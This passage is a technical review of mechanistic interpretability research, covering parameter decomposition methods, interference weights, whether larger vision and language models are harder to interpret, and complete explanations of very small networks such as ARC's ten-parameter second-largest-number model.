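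Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a component for each function, although the functions shared neurons. When the researchers ablated half of the components but spared those responsible for the current inputs, the output usually changed little. The separation was imperfect, since some components also computed part of a second function. In the pentagon test, training was brittle and needed a special adjustment. Storing each component takes as much memory as the whole network, which rules out the original method for large models.

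A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, needs less computation because it splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. It tests whether pieces are unnecessary by ablating them in random combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the random combinations with ones chosen to do the most damage. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

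Suppose two pieces of a network contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes every supposedly unused piece at once would not detect their effect, even though removing only one changes the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a fourth aim, that the important pieces must be enough to produce the output whichever of the others are removed. Otherwise, an explanation of the network's output on one input may depend on a cancellation that fails on the next.

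*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the resulting pieces had recognisable roles, and those in the attention layers usually spread across several heads, so a study of single heads would have missed them. The researchers also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotion. The edit had the effect they expected, which is better evidence than a persuasive label. But in the paper's LessWrong discussion, one participant doubts that the method could separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them are in use at every position.

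VPD also seems hard to apply to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each piece of a weight matrix to one feature of the model's activations, and train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output directly. To test interpretability, they showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, it was right 62% of the time for their method and 20% for VPD, the same as guessing. They also tested matrices from other models, including the eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B.

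These results come from the new method's developers and cover one matrix per model. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's requirement that pieces survive arbitrary ablations, after finding it had mixed or negative effects on their method. Their pieces may therefore be easier to label but less dependable when other pieces are removed.

These decompositions can also be much larger than the matrices they describe. Cao and colleagues used 24,576 rank-one pieces for one matrix in GPT-2 small. The matrix connects 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons, so it has about 2.4 million weights. Each piece needs 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so together the pieces contain about 94 million, 40 times as many as the matrix. On average, however, only 32 pieces are active on a token, and these contain about 5% as many numbers as the matrix.

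### Interference in a trained language model

Even with a perfect list of features, the weights between them can mislead. Anthropic researchers measured this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. If all tokens were equally important and shared the stream equally, each would have a capacity of 256/4,096, or 1/16.

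The researchers rewrote the model in terms of its virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one readable unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. For example, the token "IN" has a virtual weight to every token that might come next. To avoid polysemantic neurons, the researchers replaced the MLP block with a 4,096-feature transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the block's output from its input. The connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs came to about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these virtual weights reproduce the original model's output exactly.

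Some of the largest direct connections are wrong. The strongest one from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. The model has to fit all these connections through 256 dimensions, so it can't set each one independently. Other parts of the model usually outweigh the wrong connection. In ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, they favour the correct final "E".

The researchers therefore measured two things other than a weight's size. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads directly to a possible next token j, it is

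½ w² × the average of s² p_j(1 − p_j)

where s is the activity of the unit at the other end and p_j is the probability that the model gives to the token. Suppose a weight of 4 points to a token whose probability is 0.00001 whenever the connection is active, while a weight of 1 points to a token with a probability of 0.2. If both sources are equally active, the smaller weight is about 1,000 times more effective.

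A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so harmful weights have negative values. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful. In the middle of the effectiveness range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.

The model's loss was 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability. Removing the least effective 70% of its 331 million virtual weights increased the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the original number of parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original number, the model became much worse.

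They also estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights. On average, 47.6% of them lowered the loss, although many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the whole model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Even the smaller figure is nearly three times the number of original parameters, and it may be too low, because removing many weights together can have effects that removing them one at a time does not.

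A readable description of a small network may therefore be longer than the network itself. This doesn't contradict the limit on how many functions a small file can encode, since a computer can generate all 331 million virtual weights from the original parameters and the transcoder, so the virtual weights contain little new information. But the compressed form, like minified code, is hard for a person to read.

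It is still uncertain how much longer the explanation must be. The Transformer Circuits Thread study attributes the large number of helpful weights mainly to the choice of units, and suggests that better units might give a much shorter account. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and another 1,000 begin them, and each token in the first group makes each token in the second more likely by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes a million connections, while describing it by group takes 2,000 memberships and one rule. The researchers haven't found such a description for their model, and some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic. The figures therefore describe one way of expanding the model and don't set a minimum length for other explanations.

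### How closely the toy models match real networks

In the toy models, the researchers choose the features, how often each occurs and how much each matters. Nobody has such a list for a real language model. Real features also depend on each other, whereas most of the toy experiments use independent ones. When Elhage and colleagues made groups of features occur together, the networks tended to represent features in the same group at right angles to each other, with interference between different groups. A real network might therefore be fairly easy to read on text about one subject even if it is heavily compressed overall, but an explanation that worked on that text could fail on other text.

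Elhage and colleagues suspect that the pentagons and other shapes are partly specific to their toy model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated several of the experiments and found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and ignoring features changed considerably with the activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without the bias, and found an arrangement that the original analysis had missed. When both features are common and important, the network can store them in the same direction, which leaves it unable to tell them apart.

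There is better evidence for the general prediction that rarer features cause more polysemanticity. Later layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contain more polysemantic neurons, and the features there are probably rarer, since floppy ears are less common than edges. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is also direct evidence of interference in a model trained on ordinary text, though that model has only one layer.

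Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has a full dimension for each feature. Scherlis and colleagues point out that two features can be at right angles to each other but at an angle to the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features. Adding neurons wouldn't necessarily fix this.

Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough network, affect a constant share of features, or increase with size. The answer depends on how many useful features real data contain and how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next, both of which are assumptions in the toy models.

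## Whether measured interpretability falls as networks grow

We can't tell from superposition alone whether larger networks should be harder to understand, because a wider network may use its extra room to learn more features. Studies that compare networks of different sizes disagree. People understand single units about equally well in large and small vision models, GPT-4 explains neurons worse in larger language models, and ablation counts show no consistent trend with size. Few of these comparisons change only size, so differences in design and training may explain much of what they found.

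### Single units in vision models

Larger vision models might have units that are easier to understand, if extra neurons reduce superposition. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They drew 84 units at random from each model, and thirty people judged each unit by choosing which of two new images activated it more. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than the almost ten-year-old GoogLeNet.

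The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's understanding of their units did not rise or fall with accuracy. The researchers also replaced the example images with synthetic pictures optimised to activate the unit. People then did worse on every model, and their scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

The 80% figure also depends on an easy test. The researchers made the test harder for two versions of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, by replacing the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Testing two versions of one design can't show whether larger networks lose more on the harder test. The main comparison is also limited because it covers only a 13-fold range of sizes and mixes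 models with different architectures and training data.

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program and scored more than 70 million units from 835 vision models. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. For each test image q, it calculates

Δ(q) = (average similarity to strongly activating examples) − (average similarity to weakly activating examples)

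It then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the test image that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other, σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. If Δ is 0.2 for q⁺ and −0.05 for q⁻, the difference is positive, so p is above one half. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for the same units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The program also picked out the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

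The 835 models had average scores between about 0.80 and 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for roughly 30% of the variation. This correlation concerns accuracy rather than size, and wider layers tended to score higher. The researchers suggest that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. The higher scores of wider layers fit the superposition account, though they may partly reflect a layer's position in the network, which also affected the scores.

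Zimmermann and colleagues also scored the interpretability of a ResNet-50 after each of its 100 passes through the training data. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. The number of parameters never changed, so size can't explain the decline. The researchers suspect that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones.

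### Testing the test

A participant can score above chance on the two-choice test without understanding the unit, by eliminating the image that looks more like the weakly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

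In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 80%. Relative to the new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points ahead and ViT-B/32 about 27, so the correction puts the larger network first. The automated score could have the same problem, because it uses the same kinds of examples. Even an untrained network scored above chance on it, apparently because its units respond mainly to colour.

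Colin and colleagues designed a test in which participants can't find the right answer by ruling out a wrong one. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model's final representation, then showed participants images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum.

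Two of the models were vision transformers trained on labelled images. ViT-B's residual stream is twice as wide as ViT-S's (768 numbers against 384), which gives it about four times as many parameters. ViT-S scored 80.3 and ViT-B 86. When participants described features in words, their descriptions also agreed slightly more for ViT-B. The larger model was a little easier to understand, but this is only one pair of models. The autoencoders also extracted twice as many features from ViT-B, so its features may have been narrower and easier to locate.

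How the models were trained affected their scores more than size did. Four other models about as large as ViT-B, but trained on image captions or without labels, scored between 71 and 79.7. DINOv2 scored lowest, 15 points below ViT-B, while ViT-S and ViT-B differed by less than six points. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so confidence is a poor substitute for a test with right and wrong answers.

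Colin and colleagues tested six models, too few to establish their conclusion that interpretability doesn't depend on how well a model performs. The correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, but with six models only a correlation of about 0.8 or stronger would be statistically significant. The results are consistent with a moderate trade-off. The strongest predictor of a model's interpretability score was how tightly its features' activations concentrated in one part of an image, with a correlation of 0.91.

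### Automated explanations of language-model neurons

The clearest evidence that interpretability falls with size comes from OpenAI's 2023 work, which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in smaller language models. The main score is a correlation, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation is useless for predicting the neuron's activity. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of those neurons as not very interesting.

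The researchers also applied the method to models of different sizes. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of seminar notes on the work (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), says that the scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, so their averages would include more of the difficult ones. Suppose neurons in the first 12 layers of any model score 0.3 on average and those in later layers score 0.1. A 12-layer model would average 0.3, while a 48-layer model with equally wide layers would average 0.15. The first 12 layers of the larger model would be just as easy to explain, but anyone trying to understand the whole model would also have to explain the other 36.

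A low score can also result from a weak explainer. More capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations, and people's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. A stronger explainer might therefore raise larger models' scores, though it would probably raise smaller models' scores too.

The choice of unit matters even more. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147 on a mixture of random passages and ones that activated it strongly. The researchers then searched for directions in the layer's activations, each a weighted combination of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.718 for these directions, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons that the original method had tried to explain. Because the search selected for high scores, the directions are weak evidence about the layer as a whole, but they do show that a layer can contain explainable features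 that are hard to see in its individual neurons. A decline in neuron scores might therefore mean that larger models have more polysemantic neurons rather than features that are harder to understand.

OpenAI also found that models trained with different activation functions had higher scores, meaning their neurons were easier to explain. As in the vision models, interpretability can change a good deal without any change in the number of parameters.

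### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Neuron scores don't measure whether researchers can trace how a large model produces a particular answer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried this on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Earlier circuit studies had mostly used much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The researchers studied how Chinchilla selects the letter that goes with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it determines which answer is correct.

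Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers studying Chinchilla could estimate its direct effect on the scores for A, B, C and D. They subtracted the average of the four effects to find how much the component raised or lowered each letter's score relative to the others. For example, if a head adds 3 to A's score and 1 to each of the others, the average is 1.5 and the net effect on A is 1.5. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads and one MLP block each, or 5,200 components. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter.

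Lieberum and colleagues tested these components by copying their outputs from a run on a question with a different correct letter. This was enough to make the model choose that letter almost as well as it normally would. Methods developed on small models therefore worked on one 600 times larger, at least for finding the last components in the process.

Understanding those components was harder. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the queries, keys and values in one such head to three dimensions each without hurting performance. The reduced queries and keys seemed to represent an item's position in a list, such as "third". But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, list position explained only part of the head's behaviour. The direct effects also did not reliably predict what happened when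 the researchers replaced one component at a time. The two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less in that test, and the researchers could not satisfactorily explain why.

The circuit's 45 components include 13 of Chinchilla's 80 MLP blocks. MLP blocks hold roughly two-thirds of the model's parameters, so these 13 have about 7 billion, as many as an entire smaller model in the same family. Lieberum and colleagues didn't break these blocks down, and suggest that later work should use individual neurons or groups of neurons as components.

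The smaller Chinchilla models couldn't answer multiple-choice questions. When researchers scored the answer letters, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 26% of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model 25%, which is the same as guessing. The largest was right 68% of the time. The smaller models therefore had no working circuit to compare with the largest model's. The researchers suspect the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task requires a large network. A small model trained on more such questions might have learned the same mechanism.

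### Grouped-query attention and ablation counts

Venkatesh compared language models of several sizes and argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than the number of parameters. Three of the models are from Pythia, a family released for research, and three are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but have separate queries.

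With h query heads and n key-value heads in a layer, each key-value head serves r = h/n query heads. Query head i, counting from zero, computes

softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √k) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, k is the width of a head, and softmax turns the match scores into proportions. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, so heads 0 to 6 share one set of keys and values, heads 7 to 13 share the next, and so on. Each head has its own queries, so it can still attend to different tokens from the others. Sharing saves memory because a model stores the keys and values for earlier tokens while generating text, and here they take up a seventh of the space they would need if every query head had its own set.

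Venkatesh tested three behaviours. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and should predict "Ann". The induction test uses random tokens to measure copying by induction heads. In factual recall, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the number of ablations that caused 80% damage, with factual recall measured on facts that all three models in a family could recall correctly.

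| Model | Query heads disabled per ablation | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts don't rise steadily with size in either family. In Pythia, indirect object identification takes the most ablations in the smallest model. Factual recall takes 135 ablations out of 144 heads (94%) in the smallest model and 93 out of 1,024 (9%) in the largest, so as a share of heads, recall is much more concentrated in the larger model. Induction, however, involves slightly more heads in the largest Pythia model than in the middle one, and more in the two larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smallest.

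The choice of questions can matter more than size. On the facts that every model in the family knew, Venkatesh's count was 93 for Pythia-6.9B and 50 for Pythia-1.4B. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the counts were 4 and 36. Pythia-6.9B therefore looks more spread out than Pythia-1.4B on the shared facts, but far more concentrated when each model is tested on everything it knew.

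The differences between the families are larger, but they can't be attributed to attention alone, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh gave them factual questions in different formats. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these causes would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

The ablations aren't equivalent either, because disabling one key-value head in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven query heads, while an ablation in Pythia affects one. Counting query heads instead of ablations reverses the result for indirect object identification, which takes six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. For induction, the six ablations in each of the larger Qwen2.5 models affect up to 36 or 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. Only factual recall on shared facts still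 shows a clear advantage for Qwen2.5, with about seven query heads compared with at least 50 in Pythia.

Even that advantage may not reflect a circuit for recalling facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most damaging head for factual recall is head 6 in the first layer, and the five most damaging for indirect object identification are heads 6 to 10 in the same layer, which all share one key-value head. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most damaging heads for both tasks also share a key-value head in the first layer. In each model, the shared head may do something basic that every later layer needs, such as combining the pieces of a word.

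Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer as a control and found no damage. This shows that some heads are dispensable, but not that the important first-layer head is specific to facts or names. A better control would ablate that first-layer head and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. General damage to the model could also explain why the same head matters most for both easy and hard facts, a consistency that Venkatesh considers an advantage for safety monitoring.

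The paper also reports some results inconsistently. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its table gives one ablation but part of the text gives eight. Venkatesh argues that recall collapses onto a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the correct count is one, the number of ablations shows no such change, although the most damaging head does move from the fifth layer to the first. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text attributes the 97.2% drop in accuracy to the loss of one key-value head, but the table attributes it to the loss of the whole first layer, which would make the drop less surprising.

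Other work doesn't settle the question. Singh's *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives standard and grouped-query attention the same interpretability score, 6 out of 10, but the score is one person's judgement and mainly reflects which tools and theories are available for each design. On size itself, Venkatesh cites circuit-tracing work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) as finding that larger language models have denser circuits. The ablation counts neither confirm this nor rule it out.

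Pythia-160M failed the induction test, with a loss 7.7 higher than uniform guessing would give, so there was no successful behaviour to damage. One head in the ninth layer still attended strongly to the right place, which suggests that part of the mechanism was present. The model also got only 91 of the 493 test facts right, compared with 357 for Pythia-6.9B.

### More parts or less readable parts

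None of these measures shows interpretability falling steadily because of size alone. Neuron scores fall in larger language models, but neurons may be the wrong units to score. The vision studies found little difference between sizes, and the one comparison using sparse-autoencoder features found the larger model slightly more interpretable. In every case, the result also depended substantially on the training method, the activation function, how researchers divided the network into parts or the questions they asked.

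Even if people understand each unit equally well, larger networks take more work to test because they have more units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. Testing a network with ten times as many units in the same way would cost about $250,000. That network would also have about 100 times as many possible pairs of units, which single-unit tests don't cover.

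The evidence therefore supports choosing a small dense network because it has fewer parts, not because each part is likely to be easier to read. Having fewer parts helps only if the network can do the task being studied. For someone studying how a model picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the smaller Chinchilla models would have taken less work to examine, but they could not do that task.

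## How completely the smallest networks have been explained

Some tasks are so simple that a network with a few hundred parameters, or even ten, can do them well. If small size makes a network understandable, researchers should be able to explain these networks completely. How close they have come depends on what counts as an explanation, since describing a network's algorithm is easier than working out its accuracy from its weights.

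### Modular addition and proofs of accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, that is, it finds the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Hours on a clock add in the same way, but modulo 12. At 8 o'clock the hour hand is 240° clockwise from the top, and adding 7 hours turns it another 210°. The total of 450° is a full turn plus 90°, which points to 3 o'clock.

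The network stores the cosine and sine of an angle for each number, and combines them using identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle for a step of one. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. If all 113 numbers were in order around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of w, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

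Ablations supported this explanation. But the network has more than 200,000 parameters, so the regularity of the task, rather than the network's size, probably made it readable. The explanation also doesn't cover every network that does the task, because networks with a different attention design can learn another algorithm.

An explanation of this kind can be a starting point for proving how accurate a network is. Gross and colleagues did this for a different task, finding the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP block and 8,320 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of possible inputs.

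The head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. If the input is 50, 49, 12 and 3, it gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so one proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst case for the rest.

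| Proof | Computation (arithmetic operations) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, but it can't rule out an error rate almost 60 times the real one. The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each adding 1 to a score or subtracting 1 from it. If their signs are unrelated, they typically come to about 10 in total, but a proof that can't establish that they partly cancel must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a main obstacle to short proofs.

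### Mechanistic estimates and surprise

ARC supported this research but doubts that anyone will prove useful guarantees for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to assume that a network has no further structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason the same way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer, which a newly discovered pattern could overturn. When ARC applied this approach to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

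ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how mechanistic estimates differ from sampling, using a network with n-bit inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate can count only the 100 inputs already checked, which gives 100/2ⁿ, unless an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1.

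The standard that sampling sets is easy to calculate. If a network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an average squared error of

p(1 − p)/N

If a network's true accuracy is 95.3%, an estimate from 10,000 inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A single mechanistic estimate might come that close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights and averages the squared error over many altered versions.

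Surprise accounting, ARC's stricter test, asks how improbable a network's performance still seems after the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts everything in the explanation that could easily have been different, and the second measures what the explanation leaves unexplained. ARC's example is a logic circuit that has eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit to the explanation. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to about 107 bits.

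One half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the halves is always TRUE. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this standard, even a list of memorised answers can be a full explanation if no shorter one exists.

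### A complete explanation of ten parameters

AlgZoo contains networks of 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and the smallest of these is the ten-parameter network for sequences of two. Writing the two inputs as x₀ and x₁, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(u x₀)

h₂ = ReLU(R h₁ + u x₁)

scores = V h₂

where u, R and V hold the input, recurrent and output weights, and h₁ and h₂ the activations of the two hidden units after each step. Multiplying a unit's activation by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing in the output. ARC uses this freedom to set the input weights to exactly +1 and −1. Each unit's previous activation then affects itself with a weight between −1 and 0, and the other unit with a weight of at least 1.

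If x₀ is positive, only the first unit is active after the first step, and its activation is x₀. If its weight to itself is −p and its weight to the second unit is r, the totals at the second step are x₁ − px₀ for the first unit and rx₀ − x₁ for the second. Only the second unit is active when x₁ is below px₀, both are active when x₁ is between px₀ and rx₀, and only the first is active when x₁ is above rx₀. A negative x₀ gives three more cases, so the possible inputs fall into six regions.

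Within a region, no unit switches on or off, so the second position's score minus the first's is a linear function:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both a₀ and a₁ are positive, but their values differ between regions. Δ should be positive when x₀ is the larger number, because the second position then holds the smaller one.

The network is always right in the four regions where only one unit is active. For example, when x₀ is positive and only the second unit is active, Δ is a positive multiple of that unit's activation, and x₀ is the larger number. Errors can occur only where both units are active. There the network's answer changes at the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of at x₀ = x₁. Training made a₀ and a₁ equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

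The network therefore gives wrong answers only in two very thin wedges between these lines. The slopes of the lines differ by about 1/2,048, and because they are close to 45°, the angle between them is about half that in radians, or 1/4,096. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The two wedges cover

2 × (1/4,096)/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

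of all directions, very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the accuracy this precisely, while the calculation takes only a handful of operations.

ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each recurrent weight has a magnitude above or below 1. It adds 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions without errors. The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two regions adds 11 bits per region, bringing ARC's total to about 40. The four comparisons in the regions without errors follow from the magnitudes of the recurrent weights, so 36 bits might be enough.

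ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC has no separate measurement of the optimisation, so the claim of full understanding is a reasonable judgement, not a proof. The analysis also led ARC to the hand-built network with weights of +1 and −1. In that network, p and r are both 1, so the regions where errors could occur disappear.

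### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the regions one by one works when there are only six, but their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that listed every region would soon contain more bits than the weights.

Symmetries can reduce the work of analyzing a network. In the hand-built network, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the activations of the two hidden units and reverses the answer, so an analysis of positive values of x₀ also covers negative ones. Trained networks usually have only approximate symmetries, so relying on them saves computation but makes the estimate less exact.

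ARC used approximate symmetries to explain a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It produced two estimates, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation, and found that it could roughly match sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It also used the analysis to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

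The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and ARC explained only some of its 16 hidden neurons. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far, and the other neurons hardly affect them. When a new number x arrives, they approximately compute

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

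Suppose the inputs are 2, 5 and 3. After the first input, the two neurons are at 0 and 2. After the second they are at 2 and 3, and after the third at 5 and 0. Their sum is 2, then 5, then 5, which at each step is the largest input so far.

Neurons 1 and 6 use this pair to compute the maximum without one particular recent number. In the same example, leaving out 5 reduces the maximum to 3, while leaving out either of the others does not change it. These values show which number is the largest and the value of the second-largest, but the network must still compute the second-largest number's position.

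ARC built a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn and computes the maximum of the rest, with 99% accuracy. But that network needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16, most of which ARC could not match to neurons in the handmade one. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of those are densely connected. The formulas for the other five are approximate, and ARC did not work out how their errors add up. It therefore has no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and has challenged other researchers to find a method of estimating it that matches sampling.

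One of the LessWrong readers who took up the challenge found a simple formula that explained 99.2% of the variation in the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula is based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this activity, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

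In a longer attempt, Martin Keane found that the network became perfectly accurate when he set every input except the two largest to zero, and he analysed how it handles these simpler sequences. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, so its position shows when a number arrived. A smaller shift in the state encodes whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. He also noticed that the pattern of active and inactive neurons is fairly stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into one linear calculation.

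Neither attempt meets ARC's standard. Someone replying to Keane asked whether he could turn his argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. His simplified inputs also leave out the network's mistakes. The network is wrong on 4.7% of ordinary sequences, presumably because of interference from the eight smaller numbers, and an explanation that omits those numbers can't predict the error rate.

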